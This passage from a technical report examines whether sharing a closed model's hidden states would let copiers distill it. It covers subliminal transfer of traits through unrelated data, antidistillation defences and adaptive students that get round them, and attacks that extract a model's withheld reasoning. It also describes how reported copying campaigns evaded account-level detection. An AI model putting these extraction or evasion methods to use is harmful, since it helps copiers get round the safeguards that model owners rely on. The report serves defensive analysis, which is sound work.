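The gap shrinks as the student gets wider, as the theorem predicts. But the widest student had the same width and depth as the teacher, so it had room for everything in the teacher, and its gap was still large, at 0.586. Sarkar and Deka treat this gap as a fixed result of the architecture, but too little training seems at least as likely a cause. Every student trained on about 490 million tokens, which is 27 per parameter for the narrowest and only 1.2 for the widest. More training might therefore make the effect of width look even stronger.

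If the theorem holds, width limits how good a copy can become, and hidden states can only help the student reach that limit sooner. The limit may not matter to a copier who wants one skill, because the training text determines which features are important. A student trained mostly on code can use its limited width for features that matter for code.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Two models that start from the same weights can share more than the arrangement of their hidden states. Cloud and colleagues reported one consequence in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. For example, a teacher model instructed to love cats continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a student model on the rest. The student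 often starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

A simplified calculation shows why shared weights matter. Let θ₀ be the common starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's, where Δ is small. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with Δ is

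η ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its change has no such relationship to Δ.

Skills can pass between models in this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then trained a second copy of the original model on 11,000 of the first copy's answers to unrelated questions, and this student reached 59.8%. A Nemotron student, which has a different base model, scored 9.5% after the same training, compared with 9.3% for a control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%. If convergence extended to how models respond to training, Nemotron should have learned something from Qwen's answers.

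Richer signals made a large difference when the models shared their weights. In another test, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, on unrelated text, explained 38% of the variance in those outputs, while a student trained only on the teacher's chosen tokens learned the answer format but explained none of the variance.

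Sharing weights isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. The table shows how many students were more likely than any control student to name the animal, and how far those students typically rose above their own controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
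|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was more consistent when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities, and it worked in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this transfer was probably ordinary distillation. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing transferred from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one.

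The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of the student's weights instead of small added matrices, and that it weakened or vanished when the system prompt changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues found the effect with full training, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

An outsider's student could share a closed model's starting weights if the company built the closed model on a public open-weight model. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its owner's service also start from the owner's weights, and Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models this way. However, the owner also keeps the weights of a student trained through its service.

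## Undistillable teachers and antidistillation defences

The owner of a closed model can also use antidistillation, which means changing what the model reveals so that a student learns less from it. Most of these defences alter the teacher's probabilities or text, because copiers usually get nothing else. A company that shares hidden states needs to know whether any of these defences would still work.

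### A teacher with misleading probabilities

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, introduced the "nasty teacher", an image classifier that stays accurate but harms students that learn from its probabilities. They train a normal network A, freeze it, and then train a second network T to minimise

ℓ(T, y) − ω τ² KL(p_T‖p_A)

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss on the correct label y, p_T and p_A are the two networks' probabilities at temperature τ, and ω is a small weight. The first term keeps the correct answer most probable. Because of the minus sign, training also pushes T's probabilities away from A's, and changing the probabilities of the wrong answers does this with the smallest increase in ℓ.

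In the tea example, swapping the teacher's probabilities for "pot" and "car" doesn't change the loss on "cup", but it raises the KL divergence from zero to about 0.34. Customers who want only the most likely word are unaffected. A student that trains on the probabilities, however, learns that "car" is a more likely next word than "pot".

In the main experiments, students trained on the teacher's probabilities and the true labels, with 90% of the weight on the probabilities. All the teachers in the table are ResNet-18 networks.

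| Data set | Teacher, normal / nasty | Student | Student, no teacher | Student, normal teacher | Student, nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% / 94.6% | Five-layer network | 86.6% | 87.8% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4% / 77.4% | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.2% | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4% / 77.4% | MobileNetV2 | 69.1% | 73.1% | 3.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 58.7% / 57.8% | ShuffleNetV2 | 55.7% | 58.1% | 23.2% |

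Small students suffered most, perhaps because they depend more on the teacher, while a ResNet-18 student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only to 74.8%. A copier with true labels can avoid this damage entirely by ignoring the teacher. Ma and colleagues also tested copiers who had no training images and had to generate their own. On CIFAR-10 their student still reached 86.2%, compared with 92.5% when copying a normal teacher, so "undistillable" overstates the protection.

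Kundu and colleagues replied in 2021 that students can still learn from such teachers. In *Distilling the Undistillable* (2022), Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues developed two methods that increase learning from a nasty teacher by up to 68.63%. If that figure is in percentage points, it must come from a student whose accuracy had collapsed, as MobileNetV2's did, and most of the gain would only restore the accuracy it could have reached by learning from labels. They also proposed an improved defence based on what they learned from these attacks.

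### Text that teaches badly

A nasty teacher's top answer is still nearly always right, so this defence does little against someone who copies from text. Savani and colleagues introduced a defence for text in 2025, antidistillation sampling (ADS). It needs a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the copier's unknown one. The owner computes the gradient g of the proxy's loss on some task, such as mathematics. As the teacher writes, ADS changes the probability p(y) of each possible next token y to

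p′(y) ∝ p(y) exp(λ g · ∇ln s(y))

where s(y) is the proxy's probability for y. Training on y would move the proxy's weights in the direction ∇ln s(y), so a positive product means that the loss would go up. ADS therefore favours tokens that would make the proxy worse at the task. Computing a gradient for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long, so ADS shifts the proxy's weights slightly along g and measures how much each token's log-probability changes.

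Suppose the teacher gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, the products are −1 and +1 respectively, and λ is 0.5. The new probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64, so the teacher now usually writes B, which was originally less likely. A larger λ protects more but makes the teacher's answers worse. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy came with a drop of about 40% in the student's. Few companies would accept a 20% drop in a flagship model's accuracy.

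### Students that adapt

These results assume a passive copier, who trains on everything the teacher returns and weights every answer equally. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tests a student that weights each answer in proportion to exp(ηv), where v measures how much training on the answer would reduce the student's loss on the task, and η sets how selective the student is. ADS uses the same quantity as v, with the sign reversed. With η = 1, two answers with v of 1 and −1 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The student gives almost no weight to text like one ADS answer in which the teacher wrote the word "raiding" over and over.

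They also proposed a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts (PoE), which mixes the teacher's probabilities with the proxy's:

p′(y) ∝ p(y)^(1−γ) s(y)^γ

If the half-trained student in the tea example is the proxy and γ is 0.65, the probability of "pot" falls from 0.118 to 0.065 and that of "car" rises from 0.006 to 0.023, so the text moves towards what the student would have written anyway.

The teacher in the tests was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. MATH is a harder set of problems than GSM8K.

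| Test | Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1 |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| MATH | ADS | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9 |
| MATH | PoE | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, ADS lowered the passive student's accuracy by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only five, about as much as it lowered the teacher's. It also made the company take nearly three times as long to generate each answer. The adaptive student made no extra queries and rewrote nothing, so a more determined copier could probably recover more. PoE held up slightly better and was less expensive to run. Its reasoning was also easier to follow, according to a rubric-based AI judge whose scores agreed fairly well with a human's on 30 samples.

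Libon and colleagues argue that a defence can't be evaluated without first specifying what the copier can do. They describe a copier by the number of queries, the number of distinct prompts and the interface, meaning what the copier can send and what the service returns. In their ADS tests, the copier had 5,231 GSM8K problems. Deleting repetitive passages from the teacher's answers raised the student's accuracy significantly, without extra queries or knowledge of the defence. They also tested copiers who could choose the opening words of the teacher's response. Some companies allow this, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6. Their verdict on ADS depended on which copier they assumed.

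Exposing hidden states would change the interface far more than a choice of opening words does, so a defence that had been tested only on text would need new tests.

### Rewriting, withholding and restyling

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine simpler defences that alter the teacher's answers after it writes them. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 answers about mathematics, programming and general requests.

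| Defence | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ (programming) | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | – | – |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | – | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | – | – |

In 26 of the 27 combinations of defence and test, the student kept between 93% and 103% of its undefended score. The exception was removing the reasoning, which lowered only the mathematics score. The student could already solve many problems before training, so answers without reasoning may have taught it to skip its own working. A copier who noticed this could discard the data and keep the original student. Jiang tested only a copier who used each answer unchanged, with a student and teacher from the same model family.

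Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, change the teacher's style instead. Their defence acts only on users whom a separate detector has flagged, so other customers get normal answers. To make the teacher write in a given style, they add a steering vector to its hidden state x at each token:

x′ = x + α‖x‖v

where v has length 1 and α sets the strength. With x = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 0.2, the result is (4, 4). They compute v as the average difference between the model's activations on styled and ordinary answers. The four styles are rambling notes, irrelevant digressions, false starts that the model later corrects, and heavy jargon. The system picks one for each request, which makes the pattern harder to learn.

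They report that this consistently makes students worse, whatever their model family, and takes little compute. They assume that much of what small students gain from distillation is the teacher's style. Jiang's paraphrasing also changed the style but did not make students worse, which counts against this assumption. Steering may have worked better because digressions and false starts also change the content of the reasoning. The defence also depends on the detector, whose errors would give honest customers rambling answers.

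### OpenAI's figures on hidden reasoning

Companies can also withhold a model's reasoning and defend it against prompts designed to extract it. OpenAI tested whether attackers could recover reasoning the model had generated for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. When attackers targeted the reasoning for the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, Asianet Newsable reports.

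OpenAI measured all of this itself, and no outside group appears to have repeated the test. OKdiario says the automated attacks came from six different models and adapted to the system's responses. Both the model and its safeguards changed, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

If every attempt has the same chance, a 0.2% success rate means about 500 attempts per success instead of two. That makes collecting thousands of traces much harder, especially alongside account monitoring. But the rate measures extraction, not how good a student would be. OpenAI's own distillation study found that students trained only on visible material sometimes did better. Allouah and colleagues found that even passive students gained some ability from the reasoning summaries of commercial frontier models.

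### Output defences leave the hidden states alone

Most of these defences would do little to protect a company that shares hidden states. Ma and colleagues plotted the 512-number vectors that enter the nasty teacher's last layer. The classes were about as well separated as in a normal network, although the logits had shifted a lot. They concluded that their training method mainly changes the final layer's weights. A copier who received the vectors could therefore probably learn from them almost as well as from a normal teacher's. They trained no student on the vectors, so this is an inference from a two-dimensional plot.

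The language-model defences have the same gap. According to Allouah and colleagues, a defence called DOGe retrains only the teacher's last linear layer, so it can't change any hidden state for a given text. ADS and PoE only change which token the teacher picks. The teacher still computes its true hidden states for whatever text results, and the states for the copier's own prompts don't change. Ngo and Chattopadhyay use steering, which does change hidden states, but they assume that users can't see those states.

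### Altering the hidden states

An owner could instead change the vectors before sharing them. Researchers have tested a few such defences on embeddings, but apparently none on the hidden states of a large language model. The entries in the table are therefore deductions from how a student trains on hidden states.

| Change to the vectors | Does a learned projector undo it? | Does interpretability research survive? |
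|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No, but training averages it out | Yes for averages, less for single tokens |
| Rounding | No, but little is lost | Mostly |
| Dropping dimensions | No | Only for what remains |
| Secret rotation, fixed for each user | Yes | Mostly |
| New rotation for each request | No | Hardly at all |
| Noise that grows with coverage (B4B) | No | Narrow studies only |
| Watermark (EmbMarker) | Possibly | Mostly |

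Suppose the owner adds noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each of the d numbers in a hidden state h. If the student's state is s and its projector is A, the average loss is

‖As − h‖² + dσ²

The student can't change the second term, so the noise doesn't change what the student should learn, but the student needs more tokens to learn it. Fitting the linear map in the earlier example took about 4,001 tokens without noise. If the noise is as large as the signal, a million tokens reduce the error in the map's predictions to about 0.4% of the signal's variance.

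Noise does more harm to a researcher studying a single response. With 8,000 numbers per vector and noise as long as the vector, the noise along one direction is about 1.1% of the vector's length. A feature that accounts for a tenth of the length is still easy to see, but one that accounts for 1% can't be told apart from the noise at a single token. The researcher can average over many tokens, but not when the question is whether the model was being deceptive in one sentence. The owner has to add the same noise each time the same text comes in, because otherwise someone could average it out by repeating the request.

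Rounding acts like a little noise. Suppose the numbers range from −8 to 8 and have a variance of 4. Storing them in 4 bits allows 16 levels, one unit apart. The rounding error then has a variance of about 1/12, or 2% of the signal's variance. Most research would still work with this much error, and so would most copying. Rounding mainly helps the owner by allowing a data limit closer to what the researcher needs.

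Dropping dimensions removes information, because a projector can't recover a direction that the owner never sent. It works best when the owner keeps only the directions a study needs. If researchers want to know whether the model represents a request as harmful, 50 directions may be enough, and a copier would get 50 numbers per token instead of 8,000. But exploratory research, such as training an SAE, would miss any feature that lies mostly in the dropped directions. As with SAE features, the limit on directions also has to hold across all of a researcher's requests.

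### A secret rotation

The owner could multiply every hidden state by a secret rotation matrix R before sharing it, with a different R for each user. The user receives Rh and never sees h. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so

‖As − Rh‖² = ‖RᵀAs − h‖²

The student can learn any projector A, so RᵀA can also be any matrix. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same with or without the rotation.

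For example, let h = (5, 3) and let R turn vectors by 90 degrees, so the user receives (−3, 5). Suppose the student's state is s = (1, 2). The projector [1 2; 1 1] maps s to the original (5, 3), and the projector [−1 −1; 1 2] maps it to the rotated (−3, 5). Training finds the second projector as easily as the first, and the student's own layers receive the same corrections. The copier doesn't need to know R and needs essentially no extra tokens, so G is unchanged. Rotation doesn't affect a CKA loss.

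Giving each user a separate rotation makes it only slightly harder for several users to pool their vectors. Each user's data needs its own projector, but fitting one takes few tokens compared with training the student.

A fixed rotation does little harm to honest research. Researchers can still train SAEs, find directions and measure how similar two states are. They can't study individual neurons, because each number they receive combines the values of many neurons. They also can't use tools that another group built in different coordinates, or have that group check a direction they have found, unless the model's owner converts between the two coordinate systems.

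If the owner instead draws a new R for every request, a fixed projector has nothing to learn, because the same vector h points in a random direction each time and the average target is zero. But researchers also couldn't train an SAE across requests or test a finding on new text. If they found the direction for "French" in one request, the same direction would measure a random mixture of features in the next. In 8,000 dimensions, the old and new directions for "French" typically overlap by only about 1%.

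A copier could still train a student on hidden states that are rotated differently for each request. All the tokens in one request share a rotation, which preserves the similarities between them, and the student can learn to match those similarities with a loss such as CKA. A new rotation for every request therefore hinders research more than copying. A new rotation for every token would leave both researchers and copiers with only the length of each vector.

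### Penalties for coverage, and watermarks

The B4B defence penalises users whose queries are very varied. It divides the embedding space into regions, tracks what share of them a user's queries have reached, and adds more noise as that share grows. It also transforms each user's vectors differently, to discourage copiers from spreading their queries over several accounts. A projector can compensate for a fixed linear transformation, but not for the growing noise.

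B4B is rather poorly suited to a company that shares hidden states. Researchers training an SAE on a whole model need text on every subject, so they would look like copiers and get the noisiest vectors. Someone who wanted to copy only the model's skill at cyberattacks could stay within a small region of the representation space and get nearly clean vectors.

EmbMarker, also from 2023, doesn't try to stop copying. The owner of an embedding service picks some moderately common trigger words and a secret vector t. If a text contains triggers, the service returns a normalised version of

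(1 − q)e + qt

where e is the true embedding and q grows with the number of triggers. A student that copies the service learns the same habit. The owner can later send texts full of trigger words to a suspected copy and check whether its embeddings move towards t.

This works only if the owner can see the copy's vectors, and a language model trained on hidden states would normally return only text. The mark might not be in the student at all. The student's hidden states already record which words it has read, so the projector could learn to turn the trigger words into t by itself, and the copier discards the projector after training. For honest researchers, the watermark mainly adds a spurious feature, which an SAE might pick out as a strange concept shared by a few unrelated words.

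## Volume, bandwidth and detection

Most ways of altering hidden states either fail to stop a copier or spoil the research that uses them, so a model's owner may prefer to limit how many it shares. A hidden state is much larger than its token, so large exports are slow and easy to detect, but a copier may not need a large one.

### Bytes per token

The teacher in Guigon and colleagues' pretraining study had 34 layers, hidden states of 2,560 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The table assumes each number takes two bytes (16 bits). The last column uses the 168 billion tokens that their larger student trained on.

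| Signal | Per token | 1 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 168 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 bytes | 2 MB | 2 GB | 340 GB |
| SAE code, 100 active features | 500 bytes | 500 MB | 500 GB | 84 TB |
| 128 largest logits | 512 bytes | 512 MB | 512 GB | 86 TB |
| Hidden state, one layer | 5,120 bytes | 5.1 GB | 5.1 TB | 860 TB |
| Full logits | 64,000 bytes | 64 GB | 64 TB | 10,800 TB |
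| Hidden states, all 34 layers | 174,080 bytes | 174 GB | 174 TB | 29,200 TB |

Text takes two bytes per token because a token number below 32,000 fits in 15 bits. Each of the 128 largest logits needs two bytes for the token and two for the score. The SAE row allows five bytes per active feature, three for its position in the dictionary and two for its activation.

Guigon and colleagues' text collection holds about 150 billion tokens, so the larger student must have trained on some of it twice. The vectors they stored for one layer therefore probably came to about 770 TB rather than 860 TB.

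The text of 168 billion tokens takes 45 minutes to download over an ordinary one-gigabit connection (125 MB per second), and one layer's hidden states for those tokens take 80 days. But most distillation projects use far fewer tokens. The next table shows how much data some of them would have collected if they had also taken one layer of 2,560 numbers per token. The token counts for reasoning traces assume 4,000 tokens per trace.

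| Project | Tokens | Text | One layer's hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic set of 17,000 reasoning traces | 68 million | 0.14 GB | 0.35 TB |
| Copy of OpenAI's text encoder, largest run | 640 million | 1.3 GB | 3.3 TB |
| RADLADS conversion, upper figure | 700 million | 1.4 GB | 3.6 TB |
| DeepSeek's 800,000 worked solutions | 3.2 billion | 6.4 GB | 16 TB |
| Minitron's 4-billion-parameter model | 100 billion | 200 GB | 512 TB |

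Bandwidth would seriously slow someone pretraining a student on hidden states, but it would do little to slow someone fine-tuning a strong open model on one skill, because the 0.35 TB they would need fits on a laptop and downloads in under an hour.

A frontier model's vectors would be larger. With 8,000 numbers per vector and 60 layers, one layer takes 16,000 bytes per token and all of them take 960,000. The vectors for the 100-million-token research grant in the earlier example would then take up 1.6 TB for one layer and 96 TB for all 60. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters is 2 TB, so even the one-layer export is nearly as large as the model. A company that watches for large outgoing transfers to protect its weights would need to send research data through a separate, monitored channel, or its staff would get used to seeing transfers of that size.

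### What it costs to record hidden states

The owner also has to get the vectors off its processors without slowing the service for other users. Yu and colleagues measured this with their recording tool, DMI-Lib. At each point the tool's user selects, the graphics processor copies the numbers into a reserved part of its memory and continues computing. A separate program moves the copies to the server's main memory, labels them with the request and token they belong to, and saves them.

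| Test | What the tool recorded | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a fixed batch of requests | One hidden state per layer, the final layer's output and the logits | 1.0% to 3.3% |
| Processing a fixed batch of requests | Seven signals per layer | 0.4% to 6.8% |
| Live service under moderate load | Every layer's hidden states | About 6% |
| Reading prompts only | A small set of signals | 13% to 32% |
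| Reading prompts only | All 325 signals, including attention patterns | 575% to 726% |

In the last row, the model produces numbers faster than the link between the graphics processor and the main memory can carry them, so the reserved memory fills up and the model has to wait. This is more likely while the model reads a prompt, because it reads much faster than it writes an answer. DMI-Lib lets the operator record fewer signals or skip some requests when the link is full.

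Older tools were much slower. The standard recording functions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, slowed the seven-signal test by 34% to 60%. Yu and colleagues used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and a frontier model spread over many processors may behave differently. In their one test of a model split across processors, which used up to four, the slowdown was 1.7% to 3.3%.

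At these costs, a company could record one layer for a few research groups without its customers noticing. The expense therefore offers no real protection against copying, and any limit on what researchers receive has to come from the company.

### The campaigns on record

All the large copying campaigns that companies and governments have described in detail used text. These campaigns indicate how much output copiers think is worth collecting and how companies catch them.

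The allegations go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly tied to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to the law and policy site Just Security. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese laboratories. The exchanges mostly targeted coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

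Reported volumes then grew quickly. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered seven laboratories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic's report counted more than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba from May to July, 23 million for Moonshot over the same months, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and 3.4 million for Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in June and July. The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added.

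If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges total 151 billion tokens, almost as many as Guigon and colleagues' larger student model trained on. As text, this is about 300 GB. The real average is unknown, and long programming sessions could make it much higher.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its answers. Such conversations probably teach a student model less per token than prompts written for training, so the exchange counts overstate the useful data.

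The American government made its own accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

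OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, posted on 30 September, describes a smaller operation that tried to obtain the reasoning OpenAI withholds. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it shut the operation down. According to OKdiario, OpenAI said in its 20 November post that it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, and that the pace had risen markedly over the summer.

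### How much of this is confirmed

Nearly all the figures come from the accusing companies' own logs, and these companies compete with the laboratories they accuse. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. This would be strong evidence, but outsiders cannot see it. OpenAI's September post attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson notes that the post cites no technical evidence. OpenAI declined to give more details for security reasons.

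Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said then that he couldn't yet judge whether Moonshot had copied from OpenAI. The American agencies later said that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot's denial came before both this claim and OpenAI's September post, so it doesn't answer their specific allegations.

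The agencies' advisory also has problems. The agencies say that DeepSeek took data from several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of those models is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after the advisory's date for R1. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, or may have the dates wrong. Their list of models that Moonshot used also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published.

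Outsiders have confirmed two narrower points. In early July, independent researchers showed that they could recover withheld reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and OpenAI accepted that the weaknesses were real. The researchers could no longer do this after the companies responded. Their work confirms that the extraction was possible, though OpenAI says the attempts in July did not necessarily succeed. Separately, Chinese documents reviewed by Reuters show university researchers training on only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1.

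Anthropic and OpenAI, each using its own logs, accuse Moonshot of extracting reasoning in the summer of 2026. This is some corroboration, though the two companies also share intelligence with each other. Large-scale copying from text by Chinese laboratories looks very likely, but the exact volumes remain uncertain. The counts measure what copiers asked for, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how much their models improved as a result.

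### Which warning signs apply to researchers

The amount of traffic per account varied enormously between campaigns, as a simple division of the published figures shows.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, up to February 2026 | About 24,000 | 16 million | 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 1,150 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 860 |
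| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | 2,800 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | About 300,000 | 56 |
| OpenAI's July campaign, two peak days | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

Companies look for links between accounts as well as heavy use. Anthropic lists shared payment methods, coordinated timing and near-identical prompts from hundreds of accounts as signs. In Alibaba's case, the accounts used one fixed prompt, which let Anthropic tie them to a single operation, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The American agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a whole company. OpenAI also uses classifiers to check individual requests and answers for attempts to extract its models' reasoning.

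Many of these signs mean little when the user is one of a few vetted researchers with access to hidden states. The table's last column is a judgement based on how interpretability research works.

| Sign | Among ordinary customers | Among vetted researchers |
|---|---|---|
| False identities, shared payment | Strong | Rarely relevant, since the company knows who they are |
| Heavy use from the first day | Strong | Weak, because many studies start with one large run |
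| Thousands of near-identical prompts | Strong | Weak, because controlled experiments need them |
| Focus on one valuable skill | Strong | Depends on the approved study |
| Requests for withheld reasoning | Strong | Incomplete, since hidden states may contain traces of it |
| Number of tokens and layers exported | Doesn't apply | Strong, if the study plan says what to expect |

A legitimate interpretability study can look much like a copying campaign. Someone studying how a model represents security flaws might send it 50,000 short programs in the same format, half of them containing a flaw, and save the hidden states for every token. Someone trying to copy the model's skill at finding flaws might send much the same requests.

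The company can check researchers more closely than ordinary customers, though. A classifier that looks for copiers among millions of customers will wrongly flag many honest people even if its error rate is small. With 20 research groups, an employee can read each study plan and compare it with what the group exported. Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Researchers with special access will accept checks that would drive ordinary customers away.

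The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, but this standard countermeasure is unsuitable for researchers. If a company mistakenly altered an honest researcher's hidden states, it would corrupt the study, and the researcher might never find out.

### Fewer queries, more useful data

The 100-million-token grant is small compared with the campaigns. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, it equals 100,000 exchanges, less than a thousandth of the number Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. But it is about two thirds of DeepSeek's total in the February post, and Anthropic considered that total serious enough to publish.

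The text alone would give a researcher almost nothing they couldn't buy. Exame reports that Claude Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, so any customer could get 100 million for about $5,000. The extra risk comes from the hidden states, and its size depends on G, the gain in sample efficiency.

Researchers are less likely to steal deliberately when the company knows who they are, because they have careers to lose and could be sued. Knowing their identities gives less protection against a third party who breaks into a researcher's computer. Closing an account stops further queries, but a thief could still use hidden states that were already downloaded to train any number of student models, and the company would see none of that training.

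### Caps on what leaves

A company that wants to cap exports needs an estimate of N_text, the number of tokens that copying a skill would take from text alone. If C is the total number of tokens whose hidden states it shares, the grant is safe when

C × G < N_text

With N_text at ten billion, as in the earlier example, a single grant of 100 million tokens is safe as long as G is below 100. If 20 groups each receive that grant and someone pools their data, C is two billion and G has to be below five. The cap should therefore apply to the combined total for everyone with access, as well as to each group.

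N_text also varies greatly with the skill. CNAS points out that a copier can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. The academic set of 17,000 reasoning traces comes to only about 68 million tokens, so for a narrow improvement to a strong student, N_text may already be smaller than the grant. Any safe cap under the formula would then also be smaller than the grant, even when G is 1. A cap works better if the company also controls the subject matter. Hidden states for 100 million tokens of ordinary web pages are less worrying than hidden states for the same number of tokens of the model finding flaws in software.

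The unit used for the limit also matters. Under a limit of 512 GB, a researcher could take one layer of Guigon and colleagues' teacher for 100 million tokens, all 34 layers for three million, or SAE codes for a billion. Someone with the SAE's decoder can rebuild most of the hidden state from each code, so a limit in bytes would let them collect usable data on ten times as many tokens by taking SAE codes instead of one layer's hidden states. It makes more sense to limit tokens and layers separately, and to count the tokens in prompts as well as answers.

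Caps can also hinder the research. Training an SAE takes a lot of data, and Shabalin and Piotrowski trained small layers on about 330 million tokens, more than three times the grant. The company could avoid this conflict by running the researchers' code on its own machines, next to the model, and sending back only the results.

If each hidden state is a vector of 2,560 numbers, the hidden states for 330 million tokens take up 1.7 TB. An SAE trained on them, with 32,768 features, has about 168 million weights and takes up 0.34 GB, roughly 5,000 times less. A probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a hidden state contains some piece of information, has 2,561 weights and takes up 5 KB. Researchers would lose little by receiving only the SAE or the probe, although they could no longer explore the raw data freely on their own computers.

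On-site computation leaves some risk, because a researcher's code could train a student there. Guigon and colleagues' smaller student, at 123 million parameters, would take up 0.25 GB, less than the SAE, so any size limit that let the SAE out would also let the student out. Staff would have to check what the code does and what each file contains before it leaves. Limiting computing time would help, since training a capable student usually takes much longer than fitting a probe.

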